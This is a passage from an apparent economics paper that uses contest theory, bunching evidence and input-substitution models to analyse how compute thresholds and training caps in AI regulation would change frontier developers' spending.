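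In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) also asked language models to estimate compliance time. For the first draft of New York's RAISE Act, which included third-party audits, their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each year after that. These are rough guesses, since the ranges are wide and the models have no experience of complying with the law.

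*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates, with very high uncertainty, that a limited audit lasting weeks or a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that one relying mainly on direct evidence would cost $1 million or more. Continuous access with specialized technical checks could cost several million dollars a year.

The next table applies the formula to a developer planning to spend $250 million on training, assuming that compliance work costs $200 per hour and that "several million" means $5 million.

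| Estimate | Cost | Furthest the threshold can be below the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department reporting, 333 hours | $0.07 million | 2% |
| First draft of RAISE, 2,810 hours | $0.56 million | 7% |
| Limited audit, upper estimate | $0.6 million | 7% |
| Audit based on direct evidence | $1 million | 9% |
| EU draft at 10^26 FLOP | $1.5 million | 11% |
| Continuous audit | $5 million | 19% |

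A run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations costs about $225 million, 10 percent less than this developer plans to spend. If the run were its only training expense, the developer would stay at the threshold to avoid duties costing $1.3 million or more. If the duties cost $0.56 million, as estimated for the first draft of New York's RAISE Act, only developers planning to spend between $225 million and $241 million would limit their runs to the threshold. The duties California and New York have since adopted are probably lighter, so the affected range may be even narrower.

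The largest developers are far outside this range. OpenAI's run for GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP and cost roughly $600 million, so a run at 10^26 FLOP on the same chips would have cost about $60 million. Two developers with Astra-sized plans would stay at that threshold only if the duties cost about $560 million, roughly a hundred times the cost of a continuous audit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also predicts that compliance at 10^26 FLOP would cost a small fraction of development.

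That fraction is falling. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that current frontier training programmes cost hundreds of millions of dollars each and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. A developer could choose to keep a programme of that size at the threshold to avoid an audit costing $1 million to $5 million, but only if the threshold were no more than 3 to 10 percent below what it had planned. Unless legislators raise it, a threshold of 10^26 will be much further below plan than that by late 2027.

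These estimates cover staff time and auditors' fees. A duty could cost far more if it delayed a release or exposed trade secrets. A delay would also reduce the chance of winning, which a fixed K doesn't account for. But developers already do some of the required testing voluntarily, so that part isn't a cost of crossing the threshold.

### What happened at other thresholds

The prediction that firms will stop just short of costly duties can be tested wherever many firms face the same threshold. French labour law provides one of the best tests, because a firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with its own budget, form a health and safety committee, create a profit-sharing plan and report its labour contracts every month. Dismissing ten or more workers at once also becomes much more expensive.

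*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses French tax records from 1995 to 2007, covering about 2.2 million firms a year. Its main estimates use roughly 200,000 manufacturers. In most economies the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, following a power law, and the paper uses this pattern to infer what France would look like without the rule. The actual data show a bulge of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop between 49 and 50. The United States has no such bulge at that size.

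The distribution of firm sizes also helps show whether the duties impose a fixed cost or one that grows with each worker. A fixed cost keeps some firms at 49 employees and leaves a gap above that size, but doesn't discourage hiring at much larger firms. A cost that grows with each worker makes every firm above the threshold smaller, which shifts the whole upper part of the distribution down. Garicano and colleagues found such a shift, and they estimate that the duties are equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour and that this variable part matters more than any fixed part.

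In the AI contest, a duty that raised the cost of all of a developer's training by 2.3 percent would lower e* by 2.2 percent, to e*/1.023. Unlike a fixed duty, it would have this effect no matter how far the developer was above the threshold. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether a law's costs rise with the amount of training or hardly change, as The Future Society's figures suggest.

An illustrative example in the French study is close in scale to the contest formula. With a labour tax of 1 percent and a fixed cost equal to 7 percent of one worker's pay, no firm chooses to have between 50 and 59 workers. A firm at the edge of this gap would have about 61 workers without the rule. Duties worth 1.1 percent of its payroll are enough to keep it at 49, or 20 percent smaller. The example doesn't test the contest model, because these firms aren't rivals for a single prize, but their payoff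 curve is also flat near its peak.

### How to measure bunching

Bunching is when an unusually large number of firms or people sit just on the favourable side of a threshold. Economists measure it by fitting a smooth curve to the parts of the distribution away from the threshold, then counting how many more observations lie just below the threshold, and how many fewer just above, than the curve implies.

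Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, applied this idea to income tax in Pakistan, where a taxpayer's total bill jumps at certain incomes. Economists call such a jump a notch. Suppose a government taxes a person's whole income at 5 percent if it is 100,000 rupees or less and at 6 percent if it is more. Someone who earns 100,000 keeps 95,000, but someone who earns 100,500 keeps only 94,470. Nobody should choose an income between 100,000 and about 101,060, because earning exactly 100,000 would leave them with more.

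The number of people who still have incomes in that range shows how many fail to respond, whether because they don't know the rule or can't adjust their earnings. *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, the published version of the research, uses this number to correct the estimate. If 60 percent of the people expected in the range are still there, only 40 percent responded, so bunching without these obstacles would be 2.5 times the observed amount.

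In Pakistan, the bunching was large and sharp, yet most taxpayers in these ranges didn't respond. Kleven and Waseem conclude that a notch can have a very large effect even when people's underlying sensitivity to tax is modest. Likewise, the contest formula implies that when crossing a threshold brings duties, a small K can stop developers close to the line even if they aren't unusually sensitive to costs.

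Developers may also ignore the threshold because the payoff curve is flat. A developer that could avoid a $1 million duty by cutting its spending by 5 percent would gain less than $1 million, and its managers may have more important decisions to make. *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions* measures this inertia by how much people will lose rather than switch to their best option. Even a small tolerance for loss could remove the effect of a duty that costs a fraction of a percent of a training budget. The distances in the tables are therefore upper limits.

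Large steps in investment also make bunching below the threshold less sharp. In *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, Anagol, Davids and colleagues model taxpayers who can choose only from a sparse, random set of opportunities, similar to a developer's available set S. Some taxpayers can't reach the threshold exactly and stop at various points below it, while others stay above it because their next option down is too far away. This produces a wide hump below the threshold instead of a spike. Likewise, a developer whose next smaller cluster is 40 percent cheaper may pay for an audit, even if it would have cut spending by 5 percent to avoid one.

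### Chips designed to fit export limits

A supplier cut off from a large market by a threshold can redesign its product to stay below it, as Nvidia did for China. In 2022 the United States restricted exports of AI chips that reached thresholds for both computing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached the speed threshold of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then offered the A800, which eeNews Europe described as apparently compatible with the A100 but limited to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia said that customers could not program it to exceed the limit.

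The A800's data exchange speed was a third below the export threshold, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* raised the possibility that Nvidia had left room to sell a 500-gigabyte-per-second version later. Nvidia also made an export version of the newer H100, called the H800, with about half the data exchange speed, according to Data Center Dynamics.

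In October 2023 the United States changed its rules to cover performance density, which is computing performance relative to chip size, and Nvidia had to stop selling the A800 in China, as CRN's *Why Nvidia’s A800 Workstation GPU Uses A Chip Originally Made For China* recounts. Nvidia's next designs for that market were the H20, L20 and L2. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that they were right at the new limits on peak performance and performance density.

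These limits banned unlicensed exports, so Nvidia risked losing its sales of these chips in China, not just the cost of an audit. The case therefore can't show how developers respond to a small K. It does support the assumption that suppliers will build a product to fit a legal limit, like the new $1.4 billion cluster in the opening example. It also shows that a designer reduces whichever feature the rule measures. The A800 kept the A100's basic design but exchanged data more slowly. An AI developer facing a FLOP threshold would similarly look for ways to improve its model without adding to its FLOP count.

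### Why runs below 10^26 FLOP don't prove bunching

Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. This does not by itself show bunching at the legal threshold, which would require an unusual number of runs just below the line, because many runs are below it for other reasons. When the Commerce Department proposed its reporting rule in 2024, it noted in the Federal Register that the threshold was higher than the compute used to train all or virtually all models then in use. Those models were small because large runs were expensive and developers had not yet built the clusters for them.

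The Claude figures fit bunching poorly. Some of the models used considerably less than 10^26, whereas a developer avoiding the threshold would train as close to it as was safe. If, as Nesov suspects, Anthropic's most capable models are already above the threshold, keeping the others small would also gain it little, because much of the compliance cost comes with the first model to cross. Better algorithms are a simpler explanation for the smaller runs.

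Current data couldn't show whether some developers are avoiding the threshold. If we treat a run as a developer's whole training outlay and assume that duties cost $1 million, the contest formula predicts that developers planning to spend between $225 million and $247 million will keep their runs just under the threshold. This would produce a cluster of runs just under 10^26 FLOP and a gap from there to about 1.1×10^26. If duties cost $5 million, the gap would extend to about 1.2×10^26.

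Outside estimates of run sizes are far too imprecise to show a gap that narrow. Garicano and colleagues show the problem by simulating errors in employee counts. The bulge at the threshold remains visible when the typical error is about 15 percent, but the effect of the regulation is almost impossible to see at about 65 percent. Nesov's estimate for the Opus 4 models changed by a factor of two after a single disclosure, an even larger error.

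There are also too few runs to test for a gap. If 100 runs were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale across a tenfold range that includes the threshold, only about four would fall in the gap for a $1 million duty and nine in the gap for a $5 million duty. With 30 runs, only about one would fall in the gap for a $1 million duty, so finding none there would prove nothing.

A convincing test would need developers' own logs for many training runs, with FLOP counted the way the law counts them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) reports that New York and California both include later fine-tuning in the count, so a figure for pretraining alone could wrongly place a run below the threshold. Researchers could then check whether runs clustered just below 10^26 FLOP only after the laws took effect, and whether this happened more among companies that face the full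 duties than among those with less than $500 million in revenue. The evidence would be stronger if the cluster moved when a legislature moved the threshold.

Reports of planned runs would be even more informative than reports of completed ones. The Commerce Department's proposal would have required companies to report any run above 10^26 operations they planned to start within six months, and then to confirm each quarter if they had nothing further to report. If a company reported a planned run of 1.1×10^26 operations and later trained with 0.99×10^26, regulators would have had a record of the change. They could then have asked whether the company had cut the run to avoid the duties or for some technical reason.

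## Unequal developers and more than two of them

The rule that developers settle on a neighbour of e* holds for two developers with equal prizes. Frontier AI has more than two developers, and winning isn't worth the same to each. A company with many customers can sell a better model immediately, while one with few has to find buyers first. Developers also pay different prices for compute. If we measure spending in compute, a developer that pays half as much per unit behaves like one with twice the prize, so formulas for unequal prizes also cover unequal costs.

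Let v₁ be the weaker developer's prize and v₂ the stronger one's. With r = 1 and every spending level available, they spend

e₁* = v₁²v₂/(v₁ + v₂)² and e₂* = v₁v₂²/(v₁ + v₂)²

and their total is v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂). If the prizes are $4 billion and $12 billion, they spend $0.75 billion and $2.25 billion. Except where a source is named, the results below are derivations from the same contest, with r = 1 unless another value is given.

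### One developer has more to win

A developer choosing between a lower level x and a higher level y, against a rival that spends z, prefers the higher one if

(x + z)(y + z) < v·z

This comes from subtracting one payoff from the other. When L and H are the only levels available, the condition for preferring H reduces to L + H < v/2 whichever level the rival chooses. Each developer therefore still does better with the level closer to a quarter of its own prize, whatever its rival does. That may not be the level closer to what it would spend if it could choose any amount. With prizes of $4 billion and $12 billion and clusters costing $0.4 billion and $1.5 billion, both developers buy the larger cluster, although the weaker one would freely choose to spend $0.75 billion, which is closer to the cost of the smaller.

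Klunover and Morgan show with two examples that the theorem can fail completely when there are three levels. In both, the prizes are 1 and 2, which can be read as billions of dollars. Developers free to spend any amount would then choose $0.222 billion and $0.444 billion.

In one example the available levels are $0.18 billion, $0.2 billion and $0.556 billion (exactly 5/9). The stronger developer does best at $0.556 billion whatever its rival spends. The weaker developer's ideal response to that amount is $0.190 billion, and it chooses $0.18 billion, even though $0.2 billion is the nearest available level below its free choice. Its payoff is $0.064713 billion at $0.18 billion and $0.064706 billion at $0.2 billion. The difference is about $7,000 on an outlay of nearly $200 million, too little for a real company to notice.

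The failure also occurs when the margin is larger. If the levels are $0.15 billion, $0.2 billion and $0.65 billion, the stronger developer again chooses the top level and the weaker one the bottom. The weaker developer nets $37.5 million, about $2.2 million more than it would at $0.2 billion. Together they spend $0.8 billion, 20 percent more than they would if every level were available. The gap between levels pushes the stronger developer to spend more than it would if it could choose any level, and the weaker one responds by spending less.

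In Klunover and Morgan's other example, the levels are $0.111 billion (1/9), $0.2 billion and $0.667 billion (2/3), and no pair of fixed choices is stable. The table omits the top level for the weaker developer and the bottom level for the stronger one, because they would never choose them. Payoffs are in billions of dollars, with the weaker developer's first.

| | Stronger spends 0.200 | Stronger spends 0.667 |
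|---|---|---|
| Weaker spends 0.111 | 0.246, 1.086 | 0.032, 1.048 |
| Weaker spends 0.200 | 0.300, 0.800 | 0.031, 0.872 |

If the weaker developer spends little, the stronger one can save money by spending only $0.2 billion. The weaker one then matches that amount, the stronger one raises its spending to $0.667 billion, the weaker one goes back to spending little, and the cycle starts again.

Klunover and Morgan do not calculate the equilibrium in which developers randomize their choices. In that equilibrium, each developer's probabilities make the other indifferent between its two spending levels. The weaker developer spends $0.111 billion with probability 49/75, or 65 percent, and $0.2 billion otherwise. The stronger one spends $0.667 billion with probability 221/225, or 98 percent, and $0.2 billion otherwise. Expected spending is $0.142 billion for the weaker developer and $0.658 billion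 for the stronger one, a total of $0.80 billion, compared with $0.667 billion when every spending level is available.

In both of Klunover and Morgan's examples, the developers therefore spend more than they would if they could choose any amount. A hard cap that removes the top spending level leaves each developer at $0.2 billion. Their total falls to $0.4 billion, a cut of 46 percent in the first example and 50 percent in the second.

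### Three or more identical developers

Two identical developers facing two levels always make the same choice, except in an exact tie. Three may not. Their free choice is e* = 2v/9 each, and the condition for preferring a higher level still holds if z is the rivals' combined spending. When both rivals are at L, z is 2L, and a developer has no reason to move up if

(H + 2L)/3 ≥ e*

When both rivals are at H, it has no reason to move down if

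(L + 2H)/3 ≤ e*

The first inequality makes all three choosing L stable, and the second does the same for H. If e* lies between the two averages, the developers split between the levels, with two of them at H if

(H + 2L)(L + 2H) < v(L + H)

and one at H if the inequality goes the other way.

Three developers compete for a $9 billion prize, and each can buy a cluster for either $1 billion or $3 billion. If they could choose any size, each would spend $2 billion, for a total of $6 billion. That $2 billion lies between the average spending when one developer buys the large cluster ($1.67 billion) and when two do ($2.33 billion). With only the two sizes available, two developers buy the large cluster and one buys the small, for a total of $7 billion. The large spenders each net $0.86 billion and the small one nets $0.29 billion, although all three started out identical.

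The three developers split into two large and one small because each purchase of a large cluster makes the next one less attractive. A developer that moves from $1 billion to $3 billion gains $400 million if both rivals are small, gains $57 million if one is large, and loses $286 million if both are large. With two developers, the gain was the same whatever the rival did. The formula doesn't determine which of the three ends up small, but it could be whichever signs its contracts last.

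For n identical developers, e* is (n − 1)v/n². All choose L only if e* is within (H − L)/n of L, and all choose H only if e* is within (H − L)/n of H. Three developers split between L and H when e* is in the middle third of the gap. Five developers, the number Senator Becker said the California bill would cover, split when it is in the middle three-fifths. As the number of developers grows, each company's choice becomes harder to predict, but their total spending becomes easier to predict. When L and H are the only options, the total is never more than H − L away from what the developers would spend freely, whether there are two or ten.

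With three developers, a cap can also raise total spending. If a cap just below $3 billion leaves only the $1 billion cluster, the total falls from $7 billion to $3 billion, or by 57 percent. But if the cap is $2.4 billion and a supplier builds a cluster at that price, all three developers buy it, because the third no longer faces two rivals with $3 billion clusters. The total then rises slightly, to $7.2 billion. Two identical developers who start at H would always spend less under such a cap.

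### A cap that binds only the leader

Return to two developers with unequal prizes who can spend any amount up to a cap C. If C is below e₂*, the stronger developer spends C. The weaker one's best response is √(v₁C) − C, so the total is

√(v₁C)

This holds as long as

v₁/4 ≤ C ≤ v₁v₂²/(v₁ + v₂)²

Above the upper limit, the cap binds neither developer. Below the lower limit, both developers spend C and the total is 2C. Between the limits, tightening the cap by 10 percent cuts the total by about 5 percent, because the weaker developer raises its spending as the leader's falls, adding less than 50 cents for each dollar the leader cuts.

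The table shows the result for prizes of $4 billion and $12 billion, with spending in billions of dollars.

| Cap | Weaker spends | Stronger spends | Total | Weaker's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 2.25 | 3.00 | 25% |
| 2.0 | 0.83 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 29% |
| 1.5 | 0.95 | 1.50 | 2.45 | 39% |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |

Identical developers have reason to welcome a cap, but these two would disagree about it. A $1 billion cap raises the weaker developer's expected net payoff from $0.25 billion to $1 billion and lowers the leader's from $6.75 billion to $5 billion. When the leader's prize is more than about 2.4 times its rival's, every binding cap leaves the leader worse off. The contest model therefore predicts that the leading company will oppose a cap, even if the cap would save it money.

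A national cap may bind only one of two equal rivals. Suppose both value the prize at $4 billion, and the cap limits the domestic developer to $0.5 billion, half of what it would otherwise spend. The foreign developer then spends about $0.91 billion instead of $1 billion. Total spending falls by 29 percent, and the foreign developer's chance of winning rises from 50 to 65 percent.

In these cases a tighter cap always lowers the total, which agrees with Fang's result for lottery contests. When spending comes in steps, a tighter cap can raise it. Suppose developers with prizes of $4 billion and $12 billion can buy clusters at $0.4 billion, $1.5 billion or $2 billion. The stronger developer buys the $2 billion cluster. The weaker one responds with the $0.4 billion cluster, which nets it $267 million, compared with $214 million for the $1.5 billion cluster. Their total is $2.4 billion. A cap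 of $1.5 billion forces the stronger developer down to the $1.5 billion cluster. The weaker developer now nets $500 million by matching it and $442 million by staying at $0.4 billion, so it also buys the $1.5 billion cluster. Total spending rises by 25 percent to $3 billion.

The same thing happens whenever the leader's prize is above $11.4 billion. It requires a large difference in prizes and a particular set of sizes, so it is probably uncommon. But a forecaster can't be sure that total spending will fall just because the cap removes the leader's preferred cluster. The forecast also has to include how the cap affects the weaker developer's next step up.

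### When the highest spender always wins

In an all-pay auction, where the higher spender always wins, a cap can raise total spending even when contestants can spend any amount below it. Che and Gale, in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, list research and development contests as an application of this model, and suggest that limiting each company's R&D spending could increase the total and bring innovation sooner.

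If winning is worth $4 billion to the weaker developer and $12 billion to the stronger one, the weaker developer would never spend more than $4 billion, and the stronger one can always outspend it. In equilibrium, the weaker developer spends nothing two-thirds of the time and otherwise picks an amount at random between zero and $4 billion. The stronger developer always picks an amount at random from that range, and it can often win by spending little because its opponent usually spends nothing. Together they spend an average of $2.67 billion.

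A cap slightly below $2 billion prevents the stronger side from outspending a rival that spends up to the cap. By spending the full amount, the weaker side gets an even chance at $4 billion, which is worth $2 billion, slightly more than it spends. Both therefore spend up to the cap every time, and the total is almost $4 billion, an increase of nearly 50 percent. In Che and Gale's formula, a cap raises the total if it is between v₁(v₁ + v₂)/(4v₂) and v₁/2, here $1.33 billion and $2 billion. Caps from $2 billion to $4 billion leave the expected total unchanged, and those below $1.33 billion reduce it.

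The main difference from the lottery contest is decisiveness, or how strongly spending determines who wins. The next table gives expected total spending, in billions of dollars, for the same two prizes.

| Cap | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | Highest spender always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 2.82 | 2.67 |
| 1.9 | 2.76 | 3.34 | 3.80 |
| 1.5 | 2.45 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

At r = 1, the weaker developer always spends something, and a cap on the leader draws only a modest response. With these prizes, the weaker developer sometimes spends nothing once r exceeds about 1.25. At r = 1.5 without a cap, the leader spends $2.12 billion and the weaker developer spends nothing 47 percent of the time. A cap on the leader brings the weaker developer back in, and total spending rises because the weaker developer adds more than the leader cuts.

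A Tullock contest becomes an all-pay auction in the limit as r grows, but it starts to resemble one much earlier. Mealem and Nitzan, in *Contest effort*, cite a proof by José Alcalde and Matthias Dahm that every Tullock contest with r of at least 2 has an equilibrium equivalent to the all-pay auction's. Fu and colleagues find that when r is low, even a flexible cap, which taxes high bids instead of forbidding them, doesn't raise total bids.

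### How far the all-pay result extends

The increase also depends on the cap being rigid. In a comment on Che and Gale's paper, Kaplan and Wettstein point out that contestants often get around limits. For example, the party of Ehud Barak, who won Israel's 1999 election, paid a $3.2 million fine for breaking campaign finance rules. If exceeding the cap costs extra but remains possible, the stronger side can still outspend the weaker one. Kaplan and Wettstein show that money bids then fall, while total costs, including fines and the cost of less efficient methods, stay the same.

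In their reply, Che and Gale (2006) show that even a flexible cap can raise total costs if the rivals' costs differ and the cap narrows the gap. A fine that only adds to the money a bid requires doesn't do this, but a non-monetary penalty such as prison can, because it adds the same burden to both sides and so shrinks the cheaper side's relative advantage. A limit on the one input that the leader uses best can have a similar effect. An example in AI would be a compute cap that most hurts the developer with the cheapest chips.

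A small advantage that money can't remove has the opposite effect. Che and Gale's increase depends on both sides having an even chance when they both spend up to the cap. In *Politician preferences and caps on political lobbying*, the politician prefers one lobbyist, and tightening a binding cap always reduces expected contributions. Pastine and Pastine (2012), in *All-Pay Contests with Constraints*, find that when spending is equally effective, a limit always benefits an incumbent with even a small head start. If a third candidate gets more out of each dollar, a moderate cap can help that candidate, but a very strict one again favours the incumbent. An AI developer whose existing model is slightly better is like the incumbent, and one with more efficient algorithms is like the third candidate.

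Spending in steps also changes the all-pay auction. *Discrete Two Player All-Pay Auction with Complete Information*, by Dziubiński and Jahn, works out the equilibria when contestants must spend whole units. If the prizes are worth 5 and 5.5 units, the weaker side expects to gain half a unit, whereas with continuous spending it would expect nothing. Unequal spending limits matter more. According to *All-pay auctions with asymmetric effort constraints* (2019), a contestant whose limit is higher than everyone else's is the only one that expects a profit, whatever the prize is worth to each. A national cap in a winner-takes-all race would therefore give all the expected profit to a foreign rival that could spend more.

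Regulators also don't know what winning is worth to each developer. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* finds that a lower cap may raise spending in a particular contest but always lowers expected total spending when the government doesn't know how much each contestant values winning. *Bid Costs and Endogenous Bid Caps* finds that when the contestants themselves don't know how much their rivals value winning, caps don't raise the average bid if costs are linear or concave. Caps can raise it if there are many bidders and each extra unit costs more than the last, as it might when developers compete for scarce chips.

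Olszewski and Siegel (2016), in *Bid Caps in Contests*, reach a similar conclusion for large contests, even when contestants know each other's prizes. In a contest between two sides, each faces a different opponent, so a small change in the cap can bring the weaker side in all at once. In a large contest, everyone faces nearly the same competition, so spending changes gradually. The later version, *Bid caps in large contests*, distinguishes bids from their costs. A rigid cap always lowers total costs in such a contest, although bids may rise if costs are convex. For AI, that would mean developers spend less money in total but possibly use more compute.

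### Which contest is closer to frontier AI

The lottery contest fits a single generation of models better, because developers keep distinct strengths and share the market even when one outspends the rest. Some Claude models advanced the frontier with less than a fifth of the training compute of xAI's Grok 4. This suggests that outspending a rival on a training run doesn't guarantee a better model, though the evidence is weakened by the fact that Anthropic's total compute budget is among the largest in the industry.

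A race to a single decisive breakthrough could be closer to the all-pay auction. If the first company to automate AI research gained a lead that nobody could close, a small difference in spending might decide who wins. Even then, a cap would raise total spending, as in Che and Gale, only if one developer were clearly ahead of the rest. If two leaders value the prize equally, their combined spending already equals its full value on average, and no cap can raise it.

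Having two leaders also matters in the lottery contest. Suppose two developers each have a prize of $12 billion and a third has a prize of $4 billion. Without a cap, the leaders spend $3 billion each, and the third spends nothing because its rivals' combined spending exceeds its prize. A cap of $2 billion cuts each leader's spending by a third. The total falls by the same proportion, from $6 billion to $4 billion, because the third developer still stays out. It enters only if the cap is below $2 billion. With a cap of $1.5 billion, it spends $0.46 billion and the total is $3.46 billion.

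The reason, Fu and colleagues explain in their appendix, is that a leader that must still beat an equally strong rival cannot ease off, while a cap on both leaders does little to encourage a weaker developer they outnumber. OpenAI and Anthropic are close enough in revenue and compute that two leaders of similar strength are the more realistic starting point. In that case, a cap that binds both should cut total training spending nearly in proportion, as long as suppliers can deliver clusters of any size up to the limit.

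## How much spending moves from capped compute to other inputs

A developer that can't buy a bigger training run can still compete with its rival by spending the money on researchers, data or more experiments. If these improve its model nearly as much as the forbidden compute would have, a cap on run size mostly redirects spending. A contest with a single input can't show this shift, because it includes nothing else to spend on.

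### A contest with two inputs

Let c be a developer's spending on capped compute and x its spending on everything else. Suppose its competitive weight has the Cobb-Douglas form c^α · x^β. Spending one percent more on capped compute then raises its weight by about α percent, however much it spends on other inputs. The exponents α and β add up to the decisiveness r, which is at most 1 here.

Arbatskaya and Mialon (2008), in *Multi-activity contests*, derive this form from basic conditions like those behind the Tullock form, applied to each activity separately. When two identical developers can spend any amount on either input, their solution gives

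c* = αv/4 and x* = βv/4

for a total of rv/4, the same as with one input.

Now let a common cap hold both developers to C, which is below c*. The first one's chance of winning becomes

p = C^α · x₁^β / (C^α · x₁^β + C^α · x₂^β) = x₁^β / (x₁^β + x₂^β)

The capped compute cancels out, leaving an ordinary contest with decisiveness β. Each developer spends βv/4 on other inputs, as it did before the cap, so total spending falls by the full cut in compute.

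For example, suppose the prize is $12 billion and α and β are both one half. Each developer spends $1.5 billion on compute, the price of the larger cluster in the opening example, and $1.5 billion on other inputs. If a $1.4 billion cap leaves both with the $0.4 billion cluster, each developer's total spending falls 37 percent, from $3 billion to $1.9 billion. If suppliers build a $1.4 billion cluster, the total falls only 3 percent, to $2.9 billion.

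This exact result holds only if the rivals are equal. Arbatskaya and Mialon prove that restricting one activity raises spending on the others if and only if it makes the contest more even. Suppose one developer in the example pays half as much per FLOP as the other. It wins 59 percent of the time, and each developer spends $1.46 billion on other inputs. A FLOP cap that binds both removes the advantage and raises each developer's other spending to $1.50 billion. If the developer with expensive compute had an equally large advantage in research, the contest would be even before the cap and uneven after it, and each developer's other spending would fall from $1.50 billion to $1.46 billion. The change is about 3 percent in both cases, so moderate inequality hardly affects the forecast.

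### When other inputs are easier or harder to substitute

The elasticity of substitution, η, measures how readily a developer replaces one input with another. If compute becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to other inputs, the ratio of other inputs to compute rises by η percent. The Cobb-Douglas form has η = 1. When η is above 1 the inputs are substitutes, and when it is below 1 they are complements, meaning each is worth much less without the other.

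With r = 1 and two identical developers, the last dollar spent on other inputs must still buy one dollar of expected prize. This gives

x = e* · s

where s is the percentage by which a developer's weight rises when it spends 1 percent more on other inputs. A cap leaves s unchanged under Cobb-Douglas, raises it if the inputs are substitutes, and lowers it if they are complements.

To put numbers on this, let weight take the standard form with a constant elasticity,

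f = (A·c^h + B·x^h)^(1/h), where h = 1 − 1/η

and A and B are positive constants. Let θ be compute's share of spending without a cap, q the fraction of that compute spending the cap still allows, and m the factor by which other spending changes. Substituting into the condition above gives

(1 − θ)·m + θ · q^h · m^(1−h) = 1

The table gives the solution for the same example, in which both developers go from a $1.5 billion cluster to a $0.4 billion one. Amounts are in billions of dollars per developer.

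| Elasticity of substitution | Other spending | Total spending | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1.50 | 3.00 | |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 0.40 | 0.80 | −73% |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 1.31 | −56% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.50 | 1.90 | −37% |
| 2 | 2.09 | 2.49 | −17% |
| Perfect substitutes | 2.60 | 3.00 | 0% |

If other inputs are perfect substitutes for compute, a developer shifts every dollar it stops spending on compute to those inputs. This requires the other inputs to be exactly as good per dollar as the compute they replace. Hausken (2020), in *Additive multi-effort contests*, shows that when inputs add up, each contestant uses only the most cost-effective one. A developer that uses both compute and other inputs would therefore have to find them equally good per dollar.

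If other inputs are slightly less productive than compute, a cap's effect on total spending depends on how strict it is. Suppose a dollar of other inputs is as productive as 80 cents of compute. Without a cap, each developer spends $3 billion, all of it on compute. A cap of $2.4 billion cuts its total spending by 20 percent, because other inputs aren't worth buying at that level. Under a cap of $0.4 billion, it spends $2.5 billion on other inputs, so its total spending is only 3 percent lower than without a cap.

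The same thing happens whenever η is above 1. At η = 2 in the main example, no cap can reduce total spending by more than about 17 percent, and tightening the cap from $0.4 billion to $0.1 billion raises the total from $2.49 billion to $2.6 billion. This is a reason to distrust the formula for very strict caps. The formula assumes a developer could do without compute entirely, but nobody can train a language model with no compute. Substitution probably gets harder as the cap approaches zero, so η would fall.

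A cap on final runs alone affects a much smaller share of spending. In 2024 these runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's $5 billion R&D compute budget. If that budget is treated as the developer's total spending and a rule halves spending on final runs, the total falls by $250 million with η = 1 and by about $600 million with η = 0.5. With perfect complements it falls by $2.5 billion, because experiments would be useless without a final run of matching size. If the inputs are substitutes, extra spending on other inputs can offset at most the $250 million cut to final runs. So for this kind of cap, a forecaster mainly needs to know whether the inputs are strong complements.

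### Research compute and researchers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and research labour to find out whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without more chips. A forecaster needs the same number to predict how developers will respond when a rule limits the chips used for research.

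One study uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If a lab chooses the cheapest mix of compute and labour for its research, the ratio of the two should depend on their relative price. The elasticity of substitution, η, measures how strongly the ratio responds to that price. The baseline estimate of η is 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes. An alternative version gives −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

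The two versions give different results because they measure compute in different units. Over the decade, computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs bought far more of it per employee. In the baseline version, this counts as labs replacing labor with cheaper compute.

The alternative version counts compute in units of near-frontier experiments, dividing a lab's research compute by the compute it used to train its models. It is based on the idea that researchers need to test their methods at close to full scale. Models grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even as each FLOP got cheaper. Labs nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on compute, so they seem to have kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that researchers couldn't do without them.

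In the two-cluster example, total spending falls 13 percent with an elasticity of 2.58 and 73 percent with an elasticity of zero. The estimates therefore barely narrow the range of possible falls. The baseline has the better data, but Whitfill and Wu point out that if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the result, and doing so changes the result completely.

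The alternative has a serious data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the error would be harmless, since it would shift only the regression's constant. But the assumption also gives every lab the same number of near-frontier experiments in every year. That number is one of the two inputs whose relationship the regression is supposed to measure. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

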